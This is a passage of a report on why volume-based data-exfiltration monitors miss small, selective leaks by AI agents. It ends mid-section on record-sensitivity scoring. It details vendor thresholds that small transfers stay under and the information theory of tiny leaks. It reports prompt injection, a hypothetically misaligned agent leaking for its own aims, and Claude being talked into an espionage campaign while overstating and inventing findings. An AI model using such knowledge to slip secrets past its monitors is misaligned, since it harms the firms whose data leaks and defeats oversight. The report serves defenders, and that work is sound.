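# Why volume-based exfiltration monitoring fails against agents that can judge content

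## What do exfiltration monitors watch?

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of an organisation or system. An employee who copies a customer list to a memory stick exfiltrates data, and so does a hacker who uploads a database to a rented server. *Machine Learning for Detecting Data Exfiltration* (Sabir, Ullah et al., 2020), a review of 92 papers, lists usernames, passwords, strategic decisions, security numbers and cryptographic keys as typical targets. These can range in size from a single line to a whole database.

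Companies try to stop exfiltration with data loss prevention (DLP), software and rules that detect or block sensitive data on its way out. Egress means both the data that leaves a system and the route it takes, such as a mail server or a web connection. Much of the monitoring happens on these routes, and a good part of it is volume-based, which means it raises an alarm when the amount of data sent exceeds a fixed limit or the sender's usual amount.

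Counting outgoing data works against a thief who takes everything and sorts it later, but it may work much less well against an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to carry out a task, for example by reading files and sending messages. It can search a folder of documents, pick out the paragraph that matters and send only that. This is a selective leak, a small transfer of content that the sender chose beforehand for its value.

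Such an agent is usually an insider, which in security means a person or program with legitimate access that may misuse it. The term doesn't imply bad intent. Microsoft designed its Purview Insider Risk Management product for both malicious and inadvertent acts. *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025) announced that Microsoft was extending the product to AI agents because they work "like human insiders only with machine-speed data processing capabilities".

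This report uses one imaginary example throughout. An engineering firm runs an office agent that reads files on the company's shared drive, answers suppliers' questions and sends email from its own address. Its job requires it to read files and send email, so it could leak a file through the same routine actions, without a break-in, a stolen password or unfamiliar software.

### Five kinds of observation

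Sabir and colleagues point out that tools against exfiltration can examine the content of a transfer, such as names and passwords, or its context, such as the source and destination addresses. For agents, it helps to divide these tools more finely, by what they observe.

The simplest monitors count the bytes each sender transmits in a given period. They don't need to read the messages, so they still work when the traffic is encrypted, as most network traffic now is. This is an advantage over methods that have to inspect text.

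Monitors also watch the destination, which vendors commonly combine with the amount. Elastic's *Data Exfiltration Detection*, a package for the company's security software, has separate jobs that look for unusually high byte counts by destination country, region, IP address and port, and another for data written to external devices. Palo Alto Networks' *Large Upload (HTTPS)*, a rule for web uploads, raises an alert on a large transfer only if the site is not a popular upload target on that network and the machine has not previously downloaded much from it.

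A monitor can also examine the content being sent, for instance by checking outgoing text for known patterns such as the format of card numbers. This is what most people mean by data loss prevention (DLP).

In the fourth kind of observation, the monitor logs which files the agent opens and when, before anything leaves. Microsoft's *Deploy Risky AI and Risky Agents Policies* describes one such policy, which flags agents that open sensitive files on SharePoint, the company's document-sharing service. The policy also covers risky prompts, sensitive responses and sharing with outsiders, so a single product can combine several kinds of observation.

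The last thing monitors watch is the origin of the information. A system can label data and apply the same labels to anything derived from it, so that a summary of a secret file counts as secret too. Ordinary office products do a little of this. For example, one of the signals Microsoft lets customers collect is when someone downgrades or removes the sensitivity label on certain data reports.

If the office agent emailed a two-page summary to a supplier, the five kinds of monitor would record quite different information about it.

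| Observation | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Amount sent | 40 KB from the agent's machine; 11.3 MB so far that day |
| Destination | A supplier to whom the agent has often written |
| Content sent | The wording of the message and its attachment |
| Material read | Four files opened in the past hour, one of them in the board's folder |
| Origin of the information | The second paragraph derives from the board's file |

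The first two rows show normal activity. The third may also look normal, depending on how the agent worded the summary. Only the last two clearly show the problem, and a firm that relies on byte counts has neither of them.

### How a volume rule works

Cortex XSIAM, a current security product from Palo Alto Networks, is a useful example because the company publishes the timings of its rules. The rule that best fits the office agent is *Large Upload (SMTP)*, which looks for machines that send an excessive amount of data out of the network over SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers. The rule excludes the monitored organization's own mail servers, which send a lot of data by design, so we assume here that the office agent runs on its own machine and sends mail directly to the outside.

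First the system logs what each machine sends. The figures come from the company's firewalls or from monitoring software on the machine itself.

It uses these logs to build a baseline, the record of normal activity against which a monitor judges new activity. The email rule's baseline covers 30 days. Palo Alto Networks' *Analytics detection time intervals* explains that the system keeps updating the baseline because networks and habits change. A new rule also has a waiting period, 14 days for the email rule, to gather enough history to avoid many false alarms.

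Then the system sets a limit. Usually it computes one from the baseline, though for some rules the company's engineers fix the value in advance, using statistics on malicious activity recorded worldwide. A simple textbook version of a computed limit is

T = μ + kσ

where μ is the sender's average daily amount, σ is the standard deviation (how much the amount typically varies from day to day) and k is a number that the operator picks. If the office agent sends 12 MB on an average day, with a standard deviation of 4 MB, and the operator picks k = 3, the limit is 24 MB. Sabir and colleagues give a looser example of the same idea. Staff at some organisation normally attach files of 1 to 10 MB, a system learns that pattern, and an attachment of 20 MB sets off an alert.

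Finally, the system compares recent activity with the limit, using one day's activity for the email rule. If the office agent sends 60 MB on Wednesday, the system alerts the security team and suppresses repeat alerts for a day. A person then has to find out which user or program sent the data and whether anyone had approved it. If the agent sends 11.3 MB, the system sends no alert. On an average day this agent is 12 MB under its limit, and the 40 KB summary uses about 0.3% of that margin.

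Palo Alto Networks rates its email alert as Low severity, which is probably sensible because large transfers have many innocent causes. For web uploads, the company tells investigators to check whether a mobile phone backup triggered the alert, or whether the site's load balancers, which spread traffic over several servers, have distorted the baseline.

Two measures describe how much trouble such alarms cause. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are real. A monitor can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 senders a day and one of them is stealing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about ten of the 999 honest senders trigger an alarm. If the monitor also catches the thief, about one alarm in eleven is real, a precision of about 9%.

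Customers of Microsoft's product can see a measure close to precision on their dashboards. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* defines "policy alert effectiveness" as the number of alerts that reviewers confirmed over the past year, divided by the number they confirmed or dismissed in that period. The measure is useful, but it leaves out thefts that never raised an alert, so a monitor that misses every small leak can still score well.

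Because each alarm costs somebody's time, vendors also let operators ignore small transfers altogether. Meddane, in *Cisco Stealthwatch and Never trigger alarm when less than setting?*, asked on Cisco's user forum how one such setting works, and a Cisco employee replied at length. Cisco's system recalculates a baseline every day from the previous 28 days, giving preference to the last seven days and to the same day of the week. A tolerance setting determines how far above the baseline a machine may go. Around this sit two fixed values, a floor below which the alarm never sounds and a ceiling above which it always does. Put as a formula, with B for the baseline, t for the extra amount that the tolerance permits, N for the floor and A for the ceiling, an alarm sounds when the day's total exceeds

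min(A, max(N, B + t))

In the configuration under discussion, the floor was 10 MB and the ceiling 5 TB, both over 24 hours. The floor doesn't affect the office agent, whose limit of 24 MB is already higher. But an agent that normally sends 50 KB a day could send 200 times that amount without an alarm. The employee defended the floor with the example of a machine that usually sends a few kilobytes and one day sends two megabytes. The deviation is huge, but the total is "still in floppy-disk range", and Cisco would rather not have a security team investigate it.

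Other size thresholds are higher. Palo Alto Networks' *Large Upload (Generic)* (2026) covers transfers outside the web, email and file-transfer protocols, and it lowers the severity of anything under 100 MB from Low to Informational. The rule is based on the stated assumption that a machine's traffic to a given destination should stay about the same over long periods. In the company's *Cortex XDR* settings for handling large-upload alerts, the default threshold for investigation is 150 MB. These thresholds are reasonable for finding a stolen database, but they all assume that a small transfer is a minor problem.

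Defenders know that a thief can stay under a daily limit by going slowly, and they have two standard answers, the first of which is to monitor over a longer period. Microsoft offers a "cumulative exfiltration" check that compares what a user has sent or shared with what is normal in the organisation over the past 30 days, or with what is normal for the user's peers, such as people who have similar job titles or use the same SharePoint sites. It can catch a departing employee who removes a few files every evening.

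Monitors also look for regularity. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. One entry, *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017), describes attackers who send data in fixed-size pieces, or keep packets below a certain size, to avoid tripping a threshold. Its counterpart for defenders, *Detection Strategy for Data Transfer Size Limits and Chunked Exfiltration* (2025), describes how to monitor for programs that repeatedly send pieces of nearly the same size at even intervals. The defender can adjust the smallest repeated size that counts (512 or 1,024 bytes, for example), how much the pieces may differ (say 5% either way), how many transfers per minute or hour are abnormal, and which programs have good reason to make outgoing connections.

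Both answers detect a large theft that has been split into parts, either by adding up the parts or by recognising the pattern in their timing. The office agent sends its summary in one email and then goes back to answering suppliers, so there are no other parts to add up or timing pattern to recognise.

### Four ways an agent may leak

If the second paragraph of the summary did give away the board's plans, there are at least four possible explanations, and they need very different remedies.

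The agent may have made a mistake. Perhaps an administrator accidentally gave it access to the board's folder, and the agent treated the file as ordinary background. Microsoft warns that agents could send sensitive data outside the company because they are misconfigured or because a user asks them to. An employee who wants the plans to reach the supplier, but would rather not send them personally, can point the agent at the folder and ask it to "include the latest figures".

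Hostile text may also have redirected the agent. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an incoming email or a shared document, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. The supplier, or somebody with access to the supplier's mailbox, might have planted such a text. Microsoft tells customers in *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* to place agents under insider-risk policies just as they would users, and gives prompt injection as one reason. It warns that an agent outside any such policy produces no risk signal, even when it leaks data or obeys an injected instruction.

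The fourth possibility is that the model sends the information because doing so serves an aim that neither its developer nor its user intended. Researchers call this misalignment. It would be the hardest of the four to establish afterwards. An investigator can find a wrong permission in the settings, and a user's request or a planted instruction in the text the agent received, if someone kept it. An unintended aim may leave no such trace, so an investigator would mostly have to infer it by ruling out the other three.

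The cause does affect what kind of leak is likely. An agent acting by mistake has no reason to be selective, so it may well attach the whole folder, and a volume rule has a fair chance of catching that. An employee, an outsider or a misaligned model may want one particular fact. But for any given email, the volume monitor would log the same entry in all four cases, such as 40 KB sent from the agent's machine at 14:10 on a Tuesday.

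A policy that records more can sometimes separate the causes. Microsoft's policy for agents flags risky prompts as well as external sharing, so a planted instruction might show up among the flagged prompts. According to Microsoft, the policy is also triggered by activity above the agent's usual level for the day, which is the same kind of baseline rule used for employees.

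## Why was stolen data usually bulky, and can an AI agent choose instead?

Volume rules are based on the assumption that thieves move data first and judge it later. A thief who can't tell on the spot which of a company's files are worth having does best to take them all and read them elsewhere.

In *Reframing Threat Detection* (2019), written for the security company eSentire, Munson, Kichen and colleagues built a product on this belief. They divided an intrusion into six stages. The last stage, review, comes after the data has left, when somebody reads the stolen material and decides what to do with it. They argued that defenders can measure a large movement of data to an outside network, whatever route a thief uses.

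Their report contains an interview with a hypothetical "operator" who has run intrusions for governments. The company wrote both the questions and the answers, and the answers lead towards the product it was selling, a tool that links suspicious searching, copying and sending over several weeks. The interview is best read as a security company's considered guess at how a professional thinks.

She gives the interviewer two reasons for not filtering the data on site and taking only what she needs. The first is that analysts elsewhere may see value in material that means nothing to her. She says that about 75% of what she finds on a network doesn't particularly interest her, but she sends it back for others to evaluate. The second is secrecy. Defenders sometimes get hold of her scripts, and a script that picked out certain files would show them what she was looking for. That might point to her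 employer, and the victim would learn which information to lock away.

She also says in the interview that any activity inside a network risks discovery, so she does what she has to do and stops. This probably matters just as much, because nobody could read a 50 GB database, her example, in the time she would be willing to stay.

### Spies who chose what to take

The best-known leaks of the past two decades fit the belief. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables. Newspapers spent months working out which of them mattered. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, left in 2013 with a collection that a congressional committee later put at about 1.5 million documents. Snowden said he had checked every document he disclosed, but he let journalists decide what to publish.

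Other insiders took far less. Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst born in the Philippines, passed classified information to opposition politicians there. In 2005 the FBI accused him of printing or downloading 101 classified documents about the country. He knew Philippine politics and what his contacts wanted, so he didn't need to copy the whole archive.

Aldrich Ames did some of the worst damage in the CIA's history, largely by identifying its Soviet sources to the KGB in 1985. The KGB executed several of them. He also carried bags of paper out of the agency, but a list of the sources would have fit on a page. He could write such a list because his job was counterintelligence against the Soviet Union.

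Ana Montes, the senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, memorised what she read at work instead of taking documents home. She typed it up in the evening and passed it to Cuban intelligence, and did this for years until the FBI arrested her in 2001. No volume rule on the agency's network could have caught her, because she never sent the stolen information over it.

Selection is an old practice, but it used to require an unusual person. Ames and Montes had access to the right material, the expertise to recognise what was valuable, and years to read it as part of their work. An outsider who breaks into a network for a week may get the access, but usually has neither the expertise nor the time.

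An AI agent's position is closer to Montes's. Its employer gives it access because it needs that access to do its job. The engineering firm's office agent, for example, can't answer suppliers without reading the shared drive. Reading is also its normal work, so it doesn't have to leave quickly, as the operator does. The remaining questions are whether the model can recognise what is valuable and how much it costs to have it read everything.

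### Can a language model tell what matters?

Some of the best evidence on this comes from lawyers. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that answer the other side's requests. Reviewers have to find these "responsive" documents among tens of thousands of others. Their purpose is legitimate, but the task is much like that of a thief looking for particular documents.

In June 2026, the American law firm Redgrave published a test that used 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid industry. According to *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron's independent commentary on the study, a document counted as responsive only if it showed that someone had followed, broken or recklessly ignored US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Mentioning opioids or sales wasn't enough.

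Redgrave ran two reviews of the same documents. In one, a lawyer wrote instructions for a generative AI tool, Relativity's aiR, which labelled every document. In the other, a team of 24 people read documents in an order set by older machine-learning software, which learned from their decisions as they went. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results, and marked 73 as responsive.

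Cormack and Grossman (2026) give the results with confidence intervals in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. Recall is the share of responsive documents that a review found. Precision here is the share of selected documents that were responsive, whereas for alarms it was the share that were real. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Review | Selected from the sample | Of those, responsive | Recall (95% interval) | Precision (95% interval) |
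|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 224 | 64 | 88% (78–94%) | 29% (23–35%) |
| Team with older software | 120 | 47 | 64% (52–75%) | 39% (30–48%) |

The AI review took about 18 hours of one lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the team's review. Keeling, the study's lead author, concedes in *Results Are In*, published on the vendor's website, that the AI tool "cast a wider net" but argues that the extra reading is often worth it on high-stakes matters.

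Cormack and Grossman, who have studied automated document review for well over a decade, object that the comparison was unequal. The older software's selections counted only if the human team agreed with them, whereas all of the AI tool's selections counted. If both tools' selections need the team's agreement, recall is 64% for the older software and 59.5% for the AI tool. If all selections count for both, recall is 97% and 88%. They also tested a decade-old method that learns from a sample of human decisions. Trained on 2,000 decisions, it did about as well as the AI tool, and it ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware once the documents were in the right format.

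That is a serious objection for a lawyer choosing software, but it doesn't reassure a defender, because it means a cheap program can do this kind of sorting too. The language model's one advantage for a thief is that it needed only a written description of what to look for. The older method needed 2,000 documents that people had already marked, which few thieves have.

The 88% recall figure was measured against a single expert's judgments, some of which he later revised. Keeling reports that the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected and the AI tool had selected, with the tool's reasons in front of him, and changed his mind on ten. By his own revised view, he had missed at least ten of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. Cameron points out that nobody checked whether the tool's reasons were right or only persuasive, or tried to talk the expert out of the documents he had accepted.

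A fairer standard may be how far people agree with one another. Cormack and Grossman measure this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of documents that both reviewers selected by the number that at least one of them selected:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the sample, the expert and the AI tool both selected 64 documents, the expert alone selected 9, and the tool alone selected 160, so the index is 64/233, or 0.27. A stricter setting, which left out documents the tool had rated as marginal, raised the index to 0.42. The human team scored 0.32 against the same expert. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, pairs of professional reviewers scored between 0.16 and 0.35. On this task, the tool agreed with the expert about as closely as a trained human reviewer did, and more closely in its stricter setting.

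The result warrants caution because it comes from one case with one set of instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The opioid lawsuits were also widely reported, so the model may have learned a good deal about them in training, which it could not have done with a company's unpublished plans.

Search researchers have measured the same ability and found weaker results. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs, compares search systems on shared tasks. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which programs graded web passages against 22 detailed requests, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (covers at least four parts of the request). Five groups submitted 36 sets of grades, and the best set matched the human grade for only 34% of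 passages.

Some matches happen by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The best set scored 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another set matched the human grade 32% of the time but scored 0, which would happen if a program gave nearly every passage the same grade.

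These figures probably understate how well the models can choose. They count only exact matches on a five-point scale, so a 3 where the person gave a 4 is a miss, just as a 0 would be. The models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, are also well behind today's.

Upadhyay and colleagues found much better agreement when they averaged over many requests. Grades from a group of models then ranked the competing search systems in nearly the same order as human grades did. That is useful for running a competition, but it is weak evidence that a model could choose what to steal, which depends on judging a few particular documents correctly.

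Another result from the same event is more relevant to picking a few good items from a large collection. TREC scores each system from 0 to 1 on the first 30 passages it returns, with more credit for putting the best ones first. Based on human grades, the top system, which used a language model as part of its search, scored 0.69, compared with 0.35 for a standard keyword search.

Models also judge relevance better when the person asking has formally set out what they need, according to *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026). This fits the legal test, where a skilled lawyer put in about 18 hours. A thief who can write "find the price below which the board would refuse to sell the Leeds plant" gives the model a much better description than one who can only write "find anything valuable."

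None of these studies measured exactly what a selective thief needs. Their scoring mostly rewards finding every relevant document, and at the AI tool's ordinary setting, a review of all 45,004 documents would have selected about 10,000, too many for a small leak. But a thief who wants one fact can keep only the clearest of the relevant documents. That is easier than the lawyers' task if some document states the fact plainly. Current agents can probably do it when the request is specific, but the evidence that they can do it for a vague request is much weaker.

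### The price of reading everything

Suppose the engineering firm's shared drive holds 100,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so each document has roughly 1,500 words. For N documents of L tokens, at a price of p dollars per million tokens, reading them all once costs

C = N × L × p / 1,000,000

which here is 200p dollars, since there are 200 million tokens to read. In late 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model. At that price the whole drive costs $600. A one-line verdict on each document would add a little more.

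Law firms pay much more than this for a finished service. ComplexDiscovery's *We Wanted Smarter Legal Tech but Instead Got an Expensive Dependency* puts AI review at $0.11 to $0.50 per document, or $11,000 to $50,000 for the drive. Most of the difference presumably pays for software, support and profit, none of which a thief needs.

People are slower and more expensive. Redgrave's human team reviewed at most about 40 documents per person-hour. At that rate, 100,000 documents would take at least 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person and would cost at least $125,000 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field* quotes Keeling as saying that generative AI can review about two documents per second. At that speed, the same 100,000 documents would take about 14 hours.

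The bill would usually be smaller, because an agent can search the drive first and read only the likely files. If a search cut the 100,000 documents to 1,000, reading them would cost $6 at the same token price. When an employee or an outsider misuses the office agent, the engineering firm pays for the reading.

Cost and time no longer force attackers to take data out before judging it. They did constrain someone like the eSentire operator, who would have had to stay inside the victim's network and read the data there to judge it first.

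### What thieves have done with models so far

Most of the public evidence on criminal use comes from AI companies' reports on customers they have banned. These reports cover only cases that a company noticed on its own service and chose to publish.

Anthropic (2025) reported in August that a criminal had used Claude to analyse stolen financial data and work out how much ransom to demand. Claude did the work of the analysts in eSentire's last stage. It judged the data's value only after the data had been stolen, so it did not reduce the amount taken.

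In a case Anthropic published three months later, the model came closer to selecting data on site. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a state-sponsored group had Claude go through one company's data, identify proprietary information and sort its findings by intelligence value. In one example, the model worked for two to six hours, and a person then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing its recommendations and approving what to take. The model also took in far more text than it wrote, which Anthropic treated as further evidence that it was analysing the material itself rather than writing explanations for a person.

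In that example, the model downloaded the complete results before sorting them by value, and the person approved the "final exfiltration targets" at the end. Some selection therefore happened before the last transfer, but only after a bulk copy. Anthropic doesn't give the amounts, so we can't tell how much smaller the final transfer was.

More recent cases give little sign that thieves have stopped taking everything. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, some of it from mailboxes exported whole. In another case, criminals took more than a terabyte from a technology provider. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

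These thieves had a model that could sort data by value, but they used it mainly to handle more data. This counts against the claim that selective leaks have replaced bulk theft. It is weaker evidence that selective leaks are rare, because a thief who takes one paragraph is much less likely to be noticed and reported.

### Reasons to keep taking everything

Some thieves gain more by taking more data. A criminal who sells payment card records earns more from a million than from ten, and a threat to publish every customer's details frightens a company more than a threat to publish one customer's. Being better at judging content gives these thieves little reason to take less.

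The operator's first reason, that analysts elsewhere may value something unforeseen, also still partly applies. The Russian group stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. They recovered the product's architecture, its dependence on certain suppliers and details of an unannounced product. A filter that looked only for the control software, for example, might have missed some of this. A model can work from a much broader description than a script can, but it can't search for answers to questions nobody has thought of yet.

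The agent may also lack the context to recognise an answer. If the board's minutes record only "Leeds moves to March", a director knows this is the date of a sale. The office agent would have to find another document that explains the entry, and there may not be one.

Models also overestimate the value of what they find. In the espionage case of 2025, Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. Some of the "critical discoveries" it reported were public information. The group therefore had to check everything, which is easier with the whole collection. A thief who receives only a two-line summary has nothing to check it against, though asking for the original paragraph would help.

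Another obstacle is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic reports that the espionage group had to convince Claude that it was doing defensive security testing, but Claude still cooperated for long enough to launch the campaign. Refusals would help less with the office agent, since a request to summarise a file for a supplier looks like its ordinary work. They would help even less against a mistake, because the agent would have no harmful purpose to detect.

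The operator's second reason, secrecy, may be stronger for agents than it was for scripts. To choose well, a model needs a full description of what to look for, written in plain words. If the engineering firm keeps its agent's instructions, an investigator could read exactly what the thief wanted. Copying the whole drive would have revealed much less. The saved instructions help the firm only if somebody checks them, and a volume rule would give nobody a reason to. They also don't help against a misaligned model, which needs no written request from anyone.

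Continued access also reduces the need to take data in bulk. The operator risks discovery each time she is active in a network, but an employee who can use the office agent every day can ask it for one fact on Monday and, if that is the wrong one, another on Tuesday.

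## How small can a damaging leak be?

An employee who asks the office agent for a single fact adds almost nothing to the agent's outgoing traffic. The engineering firm's shared drive holds 100,000 documents. Each has about 9 KB of text, but the files also contain formatting, photographs and drawings, so assume 500 KB each, or 50 GB in all. Suppose one of the firm's suppliers wants to buy the Leeds plant, and 20 of the documents deal with the board's plans for it.

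Those 20 documents take up 10 MB. Someone who had read them could put the useful parts, such as the price and the timetable, into ten pages of notes, or about 30 KB. If the supplier only needs to know whether the board would accept £35 million, the answer is yes or no, which is one bit.

On an average day, the office agent is 12 MB under its limit.

| What the supplier receives | Size | Share of the spare 12 MB |
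|---|---|---|
| The whole archive | 50 GB | About 4,200 times as much |
| The 20 documents that matter | 10 MB | 83% |
| Notes on them | 30 KB | 0.25% |
| The answer to one question | 1 bit | About 0.000001% |

In practice the answer would be sent in an email of a few kilobytes, and a limit low enough to catch that email would also catch much ordinary mail. The sizes in the table have little to do with value. A buyer would pay more for the notes than for the single answer, but not 240,000 times more, and might well prefer the notes to the documents, which are over 300 times larger. Some assets, such as a complete customer database, need many bytes, but a price or a date fits in a few.

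Even the choice of documents can be worth stealing. Imagine that the supplier already has the archive, perhaps from an old backup, and lacks only the time to read it. The agent then needs to send nothing except which 20 documents matter. The number of bits this takes is the logarithm of the number of possible choices:

log₂ [100,000! / (20! × 99,980!)] ≈ 271

Each document number takes about 16.6 bits, so a list of 20 takes about 332 bits. The order doesn't matter, and ignoring it saves 61 bits. The remaining 271 bits fit into 34 bytes, less than half a line of plain text. With this list, the supplier would not have to read 200 million tokens.

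People who rank security alerts face a milder version of the same problem. *Data Leakage Quantification* (Vavilis, Petković and Zannone, 2014) describes a hospital where one doctor retrieves the names and addresses of 10,000 patients and another retrieves the names and diseases of 200. Ranking by amount puts the first alert far above the second, even though a disease is more sensitive than an address. A hospital that investigated its largest alerts first might take a long time to reach the second.

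### From bits to gains

Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer science, measures how much an observer learns about a secret from a system's output. Vavilis and colleagues object that its methods count bits and ignore their meaning. That is a fair criticism of the older measures, which can mislead even when the secret is a plain number.

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, applied here to a random 128-bit key. One faulty system reveals the entire key if it is a multiple of eight, and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. Another always reveals the first 17 bits. The first system is more dangerous because it reveals the whole key one time in eight, while the second leaves an attacker with 111 bits to guess, which is infeasible. Yet Shannon's mutual information, the standard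 measure of shared information, is 16.2 bits for the first system and 17 for the second, so by that measure the second leak is slightly worse.

The problem also occurs in practice. In *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric*, Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020) studied how much an eavesdropper learns about a server's private key from how long the server takes to decrypt messages. They found that mutual information typically underestimated the attacker's advantage.

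A better measure starts with what the thief can do with the information. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) uses a gain function, g(w, x), which gives the value to the thief of choosing w when the secret is x. For example, w can be a guess at a password or an offer for a factory, and the gain can be an amount of money.

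Vulnerability is the gain that a thief can expect from the best available choice. Before any message arrives, it is

V_before = max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x)

where π(x) is the probability that the thief gives to each possible secret. After a message, the thief can choose differently depending on what it was. If p(y) is the probability of message y, and p(x|y) is the probability of secret x given that message, the vulnerability becomes

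V_after = Σ_y p(y) max_w Σ_x p(x|y) g(w, x)

Leakage is the ratio V_after / V_before. Researchers usually take its logarithm to base 2, which gives an answer in bits.

Suppose the Leeds plant is worth £50 million to the supplier, who can make one offer for it. The board will accept any offer that reaches its secret minimum, which the supplier thinks is equally likely to be £30, £35, £40 or £45 million. The supplier gains £50 million minus the offer if the board accepts, and nothing if it refuses. The agent then tells the supplier whether the minimum is £35 million or less.

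| Offer | Profit if accepted | Expected profit with no message | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30m | £20m | ¼ × 20 = £5m | ½ × 20 = £10m | £0 |
| £35m | £15m | ½ × 15 = £7.5m | £15m | £0 |
| £40m | £10m | ¾ × 10 = £7.5m | £10m | ½ × 10 = £5m |
| £45m | £5m | £5m | £5m | £5m |

With no message, the supplier can expect at most £7.5 million. After "yes" that maximum is £15 million, and after "no" it is £5 million. The two answers are equally likely, so V_after is £10 million. The leakage is 10 / 7.5, or 1.33, which is 0.42 bits.

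That one answer is worth £2.5 million to the supplier. If it is "yes", the supplier can offer £35 million instead of £40 million, and the firm receives £5 million less. There are four possible minimums, so learning the exact one would take two bits, and it would raise the supplier's expected profit to £12.5 million.

### What a limit on bits guarantees

A message of k bits can multiply a thief's expected gain by at most 2 to the power k:

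V_after ≤ 2^k × V_before

A k-bit message can multiply a thief's expected gain by at most 2^k, because a thief who receives nothing can still guess the message. Suppose the thief picks one of the 2^k possible messages at random and acts on it. The guess has a 1 in 2^k chance of matching what the agent would have sent, and then the thief gains as much as an informed thief would. A wrong guess gains nothing at worst. An uninformed thief can therefore expect at least 1/2^k of what an informed one expects. In the Leeds case, one bit could at most have doubled the expected gain from £7.5 million to £15 million, and it actually raised it to £10 million.

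Issa and colleagues propose a measure of leakage for system designers who don't know what a thief wants to learn. They prove that a leak of k bits, on this measure, multiplies the thief's chance of guessing any target correctly by at most 2^k. The result still holds if the thief needs only an approximate answer, gets several guesses or has some other gain function.

The bound depends on how the thief counts gains and losses. Suppose a thief can bet £1 million at even odds on whether the Leeds sale will go ahead, and has no idea whether it will. The expected gain is zero. Learning the answer takes one bit and raises the expected gain to £1 million, so a limit on how many times the gain can multiply doesn't hold here. Alvim and colleagues avoid this by excluding negative gains, but real thieves can lose money on a wrong guess.

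The ceiling also depends on the thief's attitude to risk. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) derives a different one for adversaries who don't just average their gains. A cautious thief might average the square roots of the possible gains and then square the result, which makes a fifty-fifty chance of £1 million worth only £250,000. One leaked bit that makes the gain certain raises its value to £1 million, four times as much. For this thief, a leak of k bits can multiply the value by at most 4^k.

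A more serious weakness is that the bound limits a ratio, which can be the same for a trivial leak and a disastrous one. Alvim and colleagues imagine 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords, and a program that picks one user and reveals that user's password. For a thief who needs all 1,000 passwords, the chance of guessing them rises from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, which is still negligible. For a thief who needs any one password, the chance rises from about 0.1% to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, so the leakage is 10 bits in both cases.

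For this reason they also measure leakage as a difference, V_after − V_before. If V is measured in money, the difference is what the thief expects to earn from the message, and a rational thief would compare that with the cost of getting the message. But they point out that a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 in the chance of a correct guess is far more significant than a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, although the difference is the same. They suggest, roughly, that a leak matters only if both the ratio and the difference are large. That seems too lenient for the engineering firm, whose loss of several million pounds corresponded to a ratio of only 1.33.

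The bound gives more protection to secrets that are harder to guess. If a thief has one chance in a million of guessing an access code, a 10-bit leak raises that chance to at most about one in a thousand. Cryptographic keys are much harder to guess, so a leak of a few bits does them little harm. Business secrets are often easy to guess because there are few plausible answers. For example, a plant has only a few plausible prices, and the board will either sell it or keep it.

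The bound also weakens very quickly as messages grow. For the 34-byte list of documents, the multiplier has 82 digits. An ordinary email is thousands of bits long, so the bound rules out nothing a thief could want from one.

### Scoring records by sensitivity

If size is a poor guide, a defender can try to score the data itself. *M-score* (Harel, Shabtai and colleagues, 2012) proposed a way to estimate how much harm insiders could do with the data they have seen. The score applies to tables, such as lists of customers or patients. *tkl-Score* (Eng, 2020), a master's thesis, sets out the calculation step by step.

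First, experts give each sensitive value a weight between 0 and 1. HIV might get 1 and flu 0.1. The weights in each record are then added up, with a maximum of 1 for the total. The next step is to divide this total by the number of people in the full table who share the record's identifying details, such as job, city and sex, because a record does less harm if it could belong to any of several people. Finally, the highest record score is multiplied by a factor for the number of records:

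M = n^(1/x) × max_r [min(1, S_r) / D_r]

Here n is the number of exposed records, S_r is the sum of the weights in record r, D_r is the number of people who share its identifying details, and x sets how much the number of records counts.

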